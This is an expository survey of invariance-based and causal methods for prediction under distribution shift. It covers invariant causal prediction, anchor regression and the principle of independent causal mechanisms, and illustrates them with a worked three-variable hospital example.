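# Invariance and independent causal mechanisms as grounds for robust prediction when the causal graph is unknown

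## Predicting after an intervention when the causal graph is unknown

Most methods of statistical prediction assume that new cases will come from the same distribution as the old ones, but often they don't. For example, a model fitted to a hospital's patients last year can become less accurate when the laboratory buys a different machine or doctors start prescribing a drug that masks a symptom. Since the 2010s, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed methods that use samples from several settings, such as different hospitals, to find relations between variables that stay the same in all of them. They then predict from those relations, in the hope that they will also hold in new settings.

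The idea comes from the study of causation. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognizing in 1943 that the relation between a variable and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. The reverse inference, from a stable relation to a causal one, came much later, when Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned it into a statistical procedure in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*.

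### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. Researchers usually assume that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another. Independence fails if there is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of two of the variables. The conditional distribution of a variable given its parents is its mechanism. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains that, under these assumptions, the joint distribution of all the variables is the product of their mechanisms.

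The equations run only from cause to effect. In a gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. Pouring kerosene on the grill and lighting it replaces the equation for the flame, but leaves the equation for the meat and the position of the gas knob unchanged. Replacing one or more mechanisms like this is an intervention. It is hard if the variable no longer depends on its parents, as with the kerosene, and soft if the variable still depends on them but in a different way, as when a half-blocked burner weakens the flame at every gas level. Peters and colleagues allow both kinds, and suggest that soft interventions, such as adding noise to one variable, may be more realistic in some applications.

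An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a year, or an experiment, with its own sample and joint distribution. Two environments differ because at least one causal mechanism differs between them, but the analyst need not know which one.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. For example, a cook grilling meat who can already see the flame learns nothing more about how the meat will turn out by checking the gas knob.

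Prediction does not require causal knowledge as long as the distribution stays the same. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen imagine two genes whose activity correlates equally well with some trait. Gene A directly causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. Both genes are equally useful for predicting the trait in other organisms from the same population. But if an experimenter knocks out a gene by setting its activity to zero, the effect depends on the gene. Knocking out A lowers the trait, while knocking out B does not change it, and one cannot tell from the correlations alone which knockout will have an effect.

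### A three-variable example

Let Y be the target, the variable that someone wants to predict, and let X1 and X2 be the predictors:

- X1 = noise of variance s²
- Y = X1 + N, where N is noise of variance 1
- X2 = Y + M, where M is noise of variance t²

All noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The graph is the chain X1 → Y → X2. For example, X1 could be exposure to a cause of some disease, Y the severity of the disease, and X2 a laboratory measurement of that severity, with t² measuring how imprecise the machine is. X2 is an anticausal feature, a predictor that is an effect of the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces its method with the same chain and slightly different variances.

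Take a linear rule aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations, its error is

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)N − bM.

The term in X1 can only add to the error, so the best rule removes it by setting a = 1 − b. This leaves a mean squared error of (1 − b)² + b²t², which is smallest at b = 1/(1 + t²). With a fairly precise machine, t² = 0.25, the best rule is 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2, and its error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Predicting from X1 alone gives an error of 1, five times as large. Any ordinary training procedure will put most of the weight on X2, which is correct in this environment.

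Now the machine changes and t² takes a new value, while the hospital keeps the old rule. The rule's error is 0.2N − 0.8M, with mean square

0.04 + 0.64 t².

| New t² | Old rule, 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 | X1 alone | Best rule for the new t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1 | 0.80 |

The old rule is no longer optimal, but it still beats the rule that uses only the cause until t² reaches 1.5. Beyond that it does worse, and its error grows without limit as t² increases. A hard intervention that fixes X2 at a constant c is more damaging, because the old rule's error becomes 1 + 0.64s² + 0.64c², which exceeds 1 for any c. (Arjovsky and colleagues set X2 to a million to illustrate this.) When X2 is not fixed, a change in s² harms neither rule, because neither error depends on X1.

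If the graph is known, a safe choice is to regress Y on its parents, which here means using X1 and ignoring X2. Peters and colleagues prove for linear models that the distribution of Y given its parents stays the same under any hard or soft interventions that do not act on Y itself. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) adds that this regression has the smallest worst-case error if every intervention on variables other than Y is possible.

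That result depends heavily on the word "every". Suppose the hospital knows that t² will never exceed some bound T. The rule with b = 1/(1 + T) then has a worst-case error of T/(1 + T), which is below 1 for any finite T. With T = 4 this rule is 0.8 X1 + 0.2 X2, and its error never exceeds 0.8. So the purely causal rule is the most cautious one, the limit of the best rule as T goes to infinity, and Christiansen and colleagues note that other rules can do better when interventions are bounded. Which rule has the lower average error also depends on the interventions. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) let the strength of the effect of Y on a predictor vary at random between environments. If that strength averages zero, a rule that leaves the predictor out always does better, on average over new environments, than one fitted to the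 pooled data. If it averages something else, leaving the predictor out does better only when the variation is large enough.

The break-even point also depends on the training data, and some variety in that data makes ordinary training much harder to beat. A rule fitted at noise variance T breaks even with X1 alone when the noise variance reaches 2T + 1. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data, in effect uses the average of the noise variances as T. Pooling two equally large samples with t² = 0.25 and t² = 4 gives the rule 0.68 X1 + 0.32 X2, which does better than X1 alone until t² reaches 5.25.

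The causal graph also doesn't determine which predictors are worth keeping. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) discusses a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in two populations with different skin tones. The mechanism behind one symptom differs between the populations. If the mechanism behind another symptom is the same in both, then adding that symptom to the causes gives a relation as stable as the causes alone, and may improve the prediction. Identifying such symptoms requires knowing which mechanisms will change, which the graph's arrows alone don't show.

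### Why one sample does not reveal the graph

Usually nobody has the graph. It would be convenient to read it off the data, and for a single observational sample this is in general impossible. Set s² = 1 and t² = 0.25 in the example. Each of the following systems then produces exactly the same joint distribution of X1, Y and X2:

| Graph | Equations (noise variance in brackets) | Parents of Y |
|---|---|---|
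| X1 → Y → X2 | X1 = noise (1); Y = X1 + noise (1); X2 = Y + noise (1/4) | X1 |
| X2 → Y → X1 | X2 = noise (9/4); Y = (8/9) X2 + noise (2/9); X1 = Y/2 + noise (1/2) | X2 |
| X1 ← Y → X2 | Y = noise (2); X1 = Y/2 + noise (1/2); X2 = Y + noise (1/4) | none |

A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its variances and covariances, and these are the same in all three rows, so no amount of data from this one environment can tell the rows apart. Yet "regress Y on its parents" means regressing on X1 in one row, on X2 in another, and on nothing in the last.

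The reason is that all three graphs imply the same conditional independence, that of X1 and X2 given Y, and no other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call such graphs Markov equivalent. Observational data would rule out X1 → Y ← X2, where X1 and X2 are independent until one conditions on Y, but cannot distinguish among the three. Even narrowing the candidates to this class requires faithfulness, the assumption that no independence in the data results from effects that happen to cancel out.

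Peters and colleagues list exceptions in which one sample does identify the graph, if the equations are linear with non-Gaussian noise, if they are suitably nonlinear, or if the noise terms have equal variance. Each condition is a substantive assumption about the system, and someone who doesn't know the graph may well not know whether it holds.

### Why several environments need an assumption

A second environment adds information. Suppose the new machine has t² = 4, with s² = 1 as before. The best weights on X1 and X2 go from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2. The coefficient of Y on X2 alone falls from 8/9 to 1/3, while the coefficient on X1 alone stays at 1. This suggests, but does not establish, that X1 is the safe predictor and that the chain from X2 to X1 is wrong.

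But the reversed chain also fits the second sample if the variance of X2 rose to 6 and the equation for Y changed to X2/3 plus noise of variance 4/3. If any mechanism may change in any way between environments, every graph that fits each sample separately also fits them together. Comparing the samples can therefore rule out some of these graphs only if we limit what may change.

*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) assumes that the functions in the equations stay fixed across environments. It proves that two environments beyond the original one are then enough to determine the whole graph, however many variables it has, if the noise is Gaussian and its variances differ enough between environments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) also assumes fixed functions and proves a similar result for any acyclic model with invertible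 equations.

The environment where the rule will be used may also differ from those sampled. Bühlmann writes E for the observed environments and F for a much larger collection that contains them. For example, E could be ten countries and F all countries, or E could be the economy up to today and F that same history plus every future state. The aim is a rule whose worst error over F is small, but the data come only from E.

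Suppose ten hospitals differ only in s², so their patients have had very different exposures but all the laboratories use the same type of machine. The rule 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 is then optimal in all ten. It passes any check for stability, with an error of 0.2 each time, but its error is 2.6 in an eleventh hospital with t² = 4. More patients from the same ten hospitals would not have helped. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) explicitly requires that, for every set of predictors that includes an effect of the target, some pair of observed environments differ in the distribution of the target given that set. The ten hospitals do not meet this condition, because the distribution of the target given X1 and X2 is the same in all of them.

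No method can close this gap from the data alone. Christiansen and colleagues note that generalisation is impossible if the test distribution may be anything at all. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, say the same of any rule learned without information that relates the training environments to the new one, and add that the training data alone cannot show which mechanisms the two share. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues explain that one can test whether a relation is stable across the training environments, but not whether it extends to the new one. They believe that "no nontrivial statement" about prediction there is possible without some such assumption.

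Most of the research relies on two such assumptions. The invariance assumption is that, for some set of predictors, the distribution of the target given those predictors is the same in all environments, seen and unseen. The principle of independent causal mechanisms is that the mechanisms of a system neither influence one another nor carry information about one another. In the example, the invariance assumption holds for X1 as long as nothing disturbs the equation for Y. If the mechanisms are independent, replacing the laboratory's machine does not change how exposure leads to disease, and the machine's precision provides no information about that process.

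## The invariance assumption

The invariance assumption is that there is some set S of predictors for which the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in every environment. Such a set is called an invariant set. It may be empty, in which case the distribution of Y itself is the same in every environment. If the environment is treated as a variable E, such as the hospital or the year, the assumption is that Y and E are conditionally independent given X_S for some S.

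In the example, {X1} is an invariant set. Given X1 = x1, Y is normal with mean x1 and variance 1, whatever the values of s² and t². Given both predictors, the distribution of Y changes with the laboratory's machine because it depends on t², as do the best weights.

The invariance assumption relaxes the older assumption of covariate shift, under which the distribution of the predictors may change but the conditional distribution of Y given all of them must stay the same. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that covariate shift is the special case in which S contains every predictor.

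Peters and colleagues write the assumption as Y = g(X_S, ε), where the function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in all environments and ε is independent of X_S. This equation implies that the conditional distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all environments. Conversely, if the conditional distributions are the same, the equation holds with ε uniform between 0 and 1 and g(x, ε) equal to the value that Y stays below in a fraction ε of the cases with X_S = x. Most of their results use a linear version, in which Y is a weighted sum of the predictors plus ε. They avoid the word "causality" in the assumption, so they have to prove the link to causes.

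### Why the parents of the target are an invariant set

Suppose Y = f(parents of Y, N), and suppose that in every environment N is independent of the parents and no intervention has changed f or the distribution of N. When the parents have the value x, Y = f(x, N). Because N is independent of the parents, selecting only these cases does not change the distribution of N. So the distribution of Y given the parents depends only on f and the distribution of N, and is therefore the same in every environment.

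Bühlmann calls this proof trivial, which is fair, since the result follows almost directly from the two conditions. The independence condition follows from the usual assumptions that the causal graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent. The parents of Y are then functions of noise terms other than N, and interventions on other variables do not make them depend on N. A hidden confounder would violate the independence condition. If some unobserved habit raises both exposure and severity, part of its effect ends up in N, and N is then correlated with X1.

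The result requires very few assumptions about the rest of the system. Peters and colleagues allow interventions that change the arrows among the other variables, and even some feedback loops, as long as none includes Y. Bühlmann specifies an equation only for Y and lets the predictors have any distribution, so hidden variables may affect the predictors if they don't also affect Y.

Conditioning only on indirect causes does not guarantee invariance. Suppose a patient's workplace determines the exposure X1, which in turn determines severity. If one factory hands out masks, the relation between workplace and severity changes, although the relation between exposure and severity doesn't. The assumption also rules out interventions on Y. If a hospital starts treating the disease, f changes, and there may be no invariant set. Peters and colleagues think that in many applications one can check whether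 anything has acted directly on Y.

### Other invariant sets

The parents are often not the only invariant set. In the example, which sets are invariant depends on which noise variances differ between the environments:

| What differs | Empty set | {X1} | {X2} | {X1, X2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Only s² (exposure) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Only t² (machine) | yes | yes | no | no |
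| s² and t² | no | yes | no | no |
| Only the variance of N | no | no | no | no |

When only s² differs, a model can use X2 alongside X1 even though X2 is an effect of Y. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of Y given both predictors is proportional to p(Y | X1) p(X2 | Y), and neither factor changes. Adding X2 therefore improves accuracy without making the predictions less stable. X2 is not invariant on its own, though, because the best guess of Y from X2 alone is X2 multiplied by (s² + 1)/(s² + 1 + t²), which depends on s². For example, a high reading is better evidence of severe disease in a hospital where severe disease is common.

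Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state that, under faithfulness, the smallest invariant set that predicts best contains all parents of Y. The only other variables it can contain are children of Y and other parents of those children.

When only t² differs, even the empty set is invariant, because the machine has no effect on the disease. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the predictors that belong to every set it has not rejected. {X1} and the empty set have no predictor in common, so the method would return no predictors.

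Peters and colleagues find a similar pattern in real data when they compare ordinary yeast with yeast in which experimenters had deleted single genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the second group, which rules out the empty set as an invariant set. But the distribution of YMR321C's activity given that of another gene, YPL273W, does not differ significantly between the groups. This makes {YPL273W} a plausible invariant set, though it doesn't establish that YPL273W regulates YMR321C.

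*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies linear systems whose environments differ through disturbances added to the predictors. It gives a nearly necessary and sufficient condition for the causal model to be the only invariant prediction model. Two environments can be enough to meet this condition, however many predictors there are.

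### Observed and future environments

Bühlmann states the assumption separately for the observed environments E and for the larger collection F in which the rule will have to work. Invariance over F implies invariance over E, but not the other way round. A new environment may remove sets from the list of invariant sets but cannot add any. In the ten-hospital example, {X1} and {X1, X2} are both invariant across the original hospitals, but {X1, X2} is no longer invariant once the eleventh hospital, which has a different machine, is included.

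The data cannot show which of the remaining sets would stay invariant in F, so any method needs a rule for choosing among them. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues choose the set that predicts best. In their simulations, this rule consistently kept all the predictors when the training environments were identical, and usually dropped effects of Y that had been intervened on in training. It can drop a predictor only if including it has already broken invariance in the training environments. Peters and colleagues take the intersection of the invariant sets, which is more cautious, but their aim is to find causes rather than to predict. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that when the environments are identical, the intersection is the empty set, which predicts very poorly.

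A few labelled cases from the new environment would allow a direct test of invariance there. Without them, the choice depends on beliefs about which mechanisms might change.

### Related conditions with the same name

Researchers also use the word "invariance" for several other conditions, some weaker than the one above and some simply different.

Requiring the same conditional mean in every environment is weaker than requiring the same conditional distribution. Suppose s² rises from 1 to 3 and t² from 0.25 to 0.5. The variance of Y and the variance of the machine's noise both double, so the best guess of Y from X2 alone is (8/9) X2 in both environments. But the variance of Y around that guess also doubles, from 2/9 to 4/9. A method that checks only the mean would accept X2, although X2 is an effect of Y and its mechanism has changed. If Y can only be 0 or 1, the mean determines the whole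 distribution, so the two requirements are equivalent.

Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues) searches for features of the predictors such that the same rule applied to those features has the lowest loss in every environment. With squared loss and no restriction on the rule, the best rule is the conditional mean, so this condition is equivalent to the previous one. If the rule has to be linear, the best rule can differ between environments even when the distribution of Y given the features is the same in all of them. For example, when Y = X1² plus noise, the best straight line depends on which values of X1 are common.

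Residuals can have the same distribution in every hospital even when the distribution of Y given the predictors differs. If X2 itself is used as the prediction of Y, the error is −M, which has the same distribution in all hospitals with the same machine. But if s² differs between those hospitals, so does the distribution of Y given X2. Peters and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the residual to be independent of the predictors, and −M is correlated with X2. Full invariance also does not guarantee that the residuals have the same distribution. If severity varies more among heavily exposed patients, a hospital with many of them will have more widely spread residuals.

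Montagna and *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* use the term "invariance principle" for the assumption that the functions for all variables stay the same and only the noise changes. The second paper's motivating examples include a well-known comparison of employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which did not. The inference relies on the wage having the same effect in both states.

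This condition neither implies the invariance assumption nor follows from it. Both papers require the noise of every variable, including Y, to change in order to recover the whole graph. If the variance of Y's noise N goes from 1 to 2, the mean of Y given X1 is still X1, but the conditional distribution changes. If the noise isn't additive, even the mean can change. Conversely, a hard intervention on X2 replaces a function, which the condition forbids, but {X1} is still an invariant set.

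Many machine-learning methods look for features whose own distribution is the same in every environment. This requirement differs from the invariance assumption and can favour the wrong feature. Compare a hospital where s² = 1 and t² = 4 with one where s² = 4 and t² = 1. X2 has the same distribution in both, with variance 6, but the best coefficient for predicting Y from it is 1/3 in the first hospital and 5/6 in the second. X1 is the safe predictor, but the requirement would exclude it because its distribution differs between the hospitals.

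Another variant requires the features to have the same distribution given Y. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a system that screened photos of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 Thai clinics. Lighting, cameras and the use of eye drops differed between clinics, but the disease damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere. Suppose some sign of damage appears in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those with the sign have it. Where a tenth of patients have the disease, only 50% of those with the sign do. The probability of disease given the sign therefore changes with how common the disease is, even when the probability of the sign given the disease stays the same.

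Wang and Veitch prove that, for the kind of environment change they study, the right condition to enforce depends on the causal structure. The invariance assumption is right when the stable features are the parents of Y, but when the features are effects of Y, their distribution given Y should be constant instead. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong condition may make a model depend more on the unstable features.

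### The worst-case argument

Why prefer an invariant set when other predictors would improve accuracy on the data at hand? The usual answer concerns the worst environment that could occur. In the example, the rule (1 − w)X1 + wX2 has a mean squared error of

(1 − w)² + w²t².

Unless w = 0, this grows without limit as t² grows. So if t² can take any value, using X1 alone is the only rule of this form with a finite worst-case error.

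But the worst-case criterion is demanding. With w = 0.1, the rule beats X1 alone until t² reaches 19, which is 76 times the original noise variance of 0.25. The criterion still rejects the rule because it does worse on machines with t² above 19, even though nobody may ever install one.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't depend on unlimited noise. For any invariant set S, they show that the mean of Y given X_S has the smallest possible worst-case error over the collection of all distributions in which Y given X_S is the same as in training, under a technical condition about densities. The proof starts with any distribution Q in this collection and constructs another one, P. In P, X_S and Y have the same joint distribution as in Q, and the other predictors keep their distribution but are independent of X_S and Y. P is still in the collection. The other predictors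 are useless in P, so no rule can do better there than the mean of Y given X_S does in Q. Since this holds for every Q, no rule has a smaller worst-case error.

In the hospital example, P corresponds to a broken machine that prints random numbers with the same spread as real readings, so no reading is unusually large. With s² = 1 and t² = 0.25, the old rule, 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2, has an error of 3.08, compared with 1 for X1 alone.

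The theorem applies to any invariant set, not only to the parents. If the machines will never change, {X1, X2} is invariant over all future environments and the rule 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 is optimal. The parents are the better choice only when the collection of environments includes interventions on everything else.

In that case the causal predictor can even be the unique optimum. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, states this for linear models and arbitrarily strong interventions on all variables except Y. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, extend it to nonlinear models with additive noise. If an experimenter fixes all the predictors at a, the error of a rule f is the noise variance plus (f_causal(a) − f(a))². The causal rule's error is therefore always the noise variance, while any other rule has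 a larger error when the experimenter picks a point where it differs from the causal rule.

A predictor that uses all the stable information can do worse in the worst case than one that uses less of it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* for predictors that remove an unstable mechanism by calculating what Y would be if an intervention had set the unstable variable.

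For example, a disease affects 10% of patients, and a test always detects it but also gives a false positive for one in nine healthy patients. Hospitals differ in whom they test. One prediction rule assigns everyone a risk of 10%, for a mean squared error of 0.09. Another uses the test result, calculating risk as if doctors ordered tests without regard to the disease. It assigns 50% after a positive result, 0 after a negative one and 10% if there was no test. In a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, the test-based rule has a higher error of 0.081 + 0.025 = 0.106. Liu and colleagues explain that the earlier proof relies on ordinary conditional distributions, and that its construction of P is generally not possible for calculations like the one behind the test-based rule.

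How large the interventions must be therefore depends on their kind. If new environments only add noise to X2, the argument for using X1 alone holds only if that noise is unlimited. If they can cut the link between Y and X2 completely, the size doesn't matter. Christiansen and colleagues prove similarly that, with hidden confounders, the causal function is worst-case optimal if at least one possible intervention removes the confounding. Otherwise, in linear models, they require interventions that create unlimited variation in every direction of the predictors. They also bound the causal function's distance from the optimal function when the two differ.

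Some methods assume a limit on the interventions from the start. Anchor regression, which Bühlmann describes for linear models, splits the squared error into a part that the environment explains and a part that it doesn't, then minimises the unexplained part plus γ times the explained part. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ gives the smallest worst-case error over shifts whose squared size is up to γ times that of the shifts in the data, provided they act in the same directions. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, note that guarantees for shifts of limited size had existed only for linear models, and set out to extend them to nonlinear ones. The user still has to choose γ, either by deciding in advance how much larger future shifts might be or by testing predictions on environments left out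 of training.

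## The principle of independent causal mechanisms

The principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM) concerns every mechanism in the system, whereas the invariance assumption concerns only the conditional distribution of the target. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) splits the principle into two requirements. The first, no influence, is that changing one mechanism does not change any other. The second, no information, is that knowing some of the mechanisms does not help anyone work out another.

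A system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. If an engineer builds two machines to the same faulty design, replacing one does not affect the other, but examining one reveals a lot about the other. But two machines of unrelated design may share a power supply, so that altering one disturbs the other.

The principle concerns mechanisms, which can be independent even when the variables they produce are correlated, as exposure and severity are with s² = 1 (correlation 0.71). Independent noise terms do not guarantee independent mechanisms. Suppose the noise in X1 and the noise in Y are independent, but both have a variance of exactly 3.81947. The two mechanisms then share a parameter value, and that match needs an explanation. *Causal Inference* (2025) derives the principle from independent noise terms plus autonomy, but it defines the principle as each module staying the same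 when the distributions of other variables change, which covers only the part about mechanisms not influencing each other.

The principle also does not imply that mechanisms stay constant. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The altitudes differ between the countries, but the distribution of temperature given altitude is nearly the same, because the same physics produces it. If the climate warms by two degrees, that distribution changes everywhere. The principle still holds, because the warming leaves the altitudes unchanged and they carry no information about it. It would hold even if a weather service moved its stations uphill in the same year, as long as neither change caused the other and they had no common cause.

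### From autonomy to independent mechanisms

The no-influence half is much older than the principle's name. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, traces it to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who introduced the concepts of autonomy and confluence around 1930. According to Cartwright, in *A Case Study in Realism*, Frisch regarded a feature of a system as highly autonomous if it could stay the same when other features changed. A confluent relation results from several structural equations together. Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer report that Frisch explained the difference between "structural" and "confluent" relations at a meeting in Oxford in 1936, while discussing a paper by his student Haavelmo.

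Haavelmo illustrated autonomy with a car on a flat, dry road, an example Cartwright quotes. Speed tests would give an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. But this relation has little autonomy, because it could break down as soon as any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction would survive such a change. Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree and distinguished it from persistence in the data, since a fragile relation may persist for decades if nothing disturbs it.

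Cartwright illustrates the problem with one of Frisch's derivations. Combining two structural equations gives a new equation whose three coefficients all depend on the same underlying parameters. A policymaker who wants to change one coefficient can't assume that the other two will stay the same, and can't tell from the new equation how they will change.

In 1989, John Aldrich set out the history of these ideas in economics. Schölkopf and colleagues mention a criterion that Kevin Hoover attributes to Herbert Simon. Under this criterion, the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. Qin notes that autonomy and confluence have disappeared from econometrics textbooks, and that only fragments survive in mainstream practice.

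The no-information half came later, from computer science. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) defined it mathematically in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, building on a postulate by Lemeire and Dirkx. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) then applied the idea to prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, under the name "independence of mechanism and input". They assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that produces its effect contain no information about each other, and that a change in one is no reason to believe the other changes at the same time. Their example is RNA splicing, the cutting and rejoining of the RNA copied from genes. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may be much the same, so a causal model of it could work for a new species.

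### Why direction matters

We can factorise any joint distribution of X1 and Y as p(X1) p(Y | X1) or as p(Y) p(X1 | Y). Both are mathematically valid, but only the first corresponds to the mechanisms in the example. The table compares an original hospital with one where exposure varies more and one where the disease process is noisier.

| | Original | s² rises to 4 | Variance of N rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
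| *Causal factorisation* | | | |
| Variance of X1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Slope of Y on X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of Y given X1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| *Reverse factorisation* | | | |
| Variance of Y | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Slope of X1 on Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance of X1 given Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When s² rises from 1 to 4, p(X1) changes in the causal factorisation and p(Y | X1) stays the same. In the reverse factorisation, both p(Y) and p(X1 | Y) change. The variance of Y, which is s² + 1, goes from 2 to 5, and the slope of X1 on Y, which is s²/(s² + 1), goes from 0.5 to 0.8. This is Frisch's problem again, since both quantities depend on s².

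If severity caused exposure, two mechanisms would have to change at once and by matching amounts. If v is the variance of Y, the slope has to be (v − 1)/v, which is 0.5 for v = 2 and 0.8 for v = 5. One such coincidence isn't conclusive, because independent mechanisms can happen to change at the same time. But if twenty hospitals with different values of s² all lie on this curve, explaining the pattern with severity as the cause requires something that coordinates the two mechanisms, while explaining it with exposure as the cause requires only differences in exposure.

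The reversed chain can fit any new environment if its mechanisms may change to suit, but the ICM principle makes such tailored changes suspicious.

### Algorithmic independence

"No influence" has the fairly direct meaning that one could intervene on each mechanism separately. "No information" is harder to define, because statistical independence is a relation between random variables, while a mechanism is a distribution and is fixed within a single environment. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) still calls the related idea of invariant mechanisms "formally somewhat elusive", and proposes to define it through symmetry, as what stays the same when one exchanges the system in question for an observed one.

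Janzing and Schölkopf's solution is to measure information by the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The information that two strings share is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. In other words, it is the number of bits that one saves by describing them together. Two strings are algorithmically independent if this is about zero.

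Two long strings can match and still share little information. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits of π. The match is not evidence of collusion, because a short program can print the digits, so describing both strings together is only slightly shorter than describing them separately. For the same reason, it would not be suspicious if two noise terms both had a variance of 1, but a shared variance of 3.81947 would be.

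To apply this to mechanisms, they picture p(X) as a source that emits values of X and p(Y | X) as a machine that turns each value into a value of Y. If the descriptions of the source and the machine share information, there must be some link between them beyond the values that pass from one to the other, such as a common designer. Their postulate is that a causal graph is acceptable only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the mechanisms:

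K(p(X1, …, Xn)) = Σ K(p(Xi | parents of Xi)),

again up to a constant. If no graph satisfies this, they reject all of them and infer something that such graphs leave out, for example a hidden common cause, a feedback loop or biased selection of the sample.

The descriptions must be separate. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that if each description may use the shortest descriptions of the parents, the total length is the same for all Markov equivalent graphs. Choosing between such graphs by the shortest total requires the additional assumption that the true mechanisms are independent.

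One of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples shows where the savings come from. Let X be a valve that is open or closed equally often, and let Y be a pressure reading with normal noise of variance 1, centred on 7 when the valve is open and on 3 when it is closed. (The numbers and the valve are only for illustration.) The distribution of Y has two peaks, at 3 and 7. The probability that the valve is open, given a reading y, is

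½ (1 + tanh(2(y − 5))).

It is 50% at a reading of 5, halfway between the peaks, and 88% at 5.5. In general, the distribution of Y depends on the midpoint μ, the distance λ from the midpoint to each peak, and the noise variance σ². The curve for X given Y depends on μ and λ/σ², so the parameters that describe the distribution of Y also determine the curve.

If pressure controlled the valve, it would be a strange coincidence for the valve to switch halfway between two peaks in the pressure distribution, with a steepness that matches their width. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine changing the curve to break this match, for example by moving the switching point to 6. The two factors would then be independent, but the readings for an open valve would no longer follow a normal distribution. They conclude that the information shared by the two factors is enough to reject the direction from Y to X,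 without examining the other direction.

The same coincidence is useful for prediction. A large set of pressure readings, with no record of the valve, would reveal both peaks and therefore the whole curve, except for which peak belongs to the open valve. A few labelled cases would show which one does. Learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled cases is called semi-supervised learning. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that it should not help when predicting an effect from its causes, because the distribution of the causes contains no information about the mechanism. It can help when predicting a cause from its effects, as in recognising handwritten digits, where the writer's intention produces the image. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) adds that in some such cases the inputs provably carry information about the conditional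 distribution. According to Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, a meta-analysis of published benchmarks was consistent with the 2012 prediction, as was later work on language.

The running example is less favourable. Suppose s² and the variance of N are arbitrary numbers with many digits, and the slope of Y on X1 is exactly 1. The causal factorisation then takes two long numbers to describe. The reverse factorisation takes three, the variance of Y for one factor and the slope b and remaining variance r for the other. One of these is redundant, because b and r determine the variance of Y, which is r/(b(1 − b)), or 5 when b = 0.8 and r = 0.8, as in the table. But this redundancy exists only because the slope of Y on X1 is a simple number. If it were 1.37264, each direction would need three long numbers and the asymmetry would vanish. So in linear Gaussian systems, even a perfect measure of description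 length may not reveal the causal direction from one environment.

Nobody has a perfect measure of shared information. *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity* (2019) notes that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, because of the halting problem, or even approximated to arbitrary precision. It also involves constants that depend on the choice of programming language, so for two particular objects there is no fixed threshold at which shared information becomes significant.

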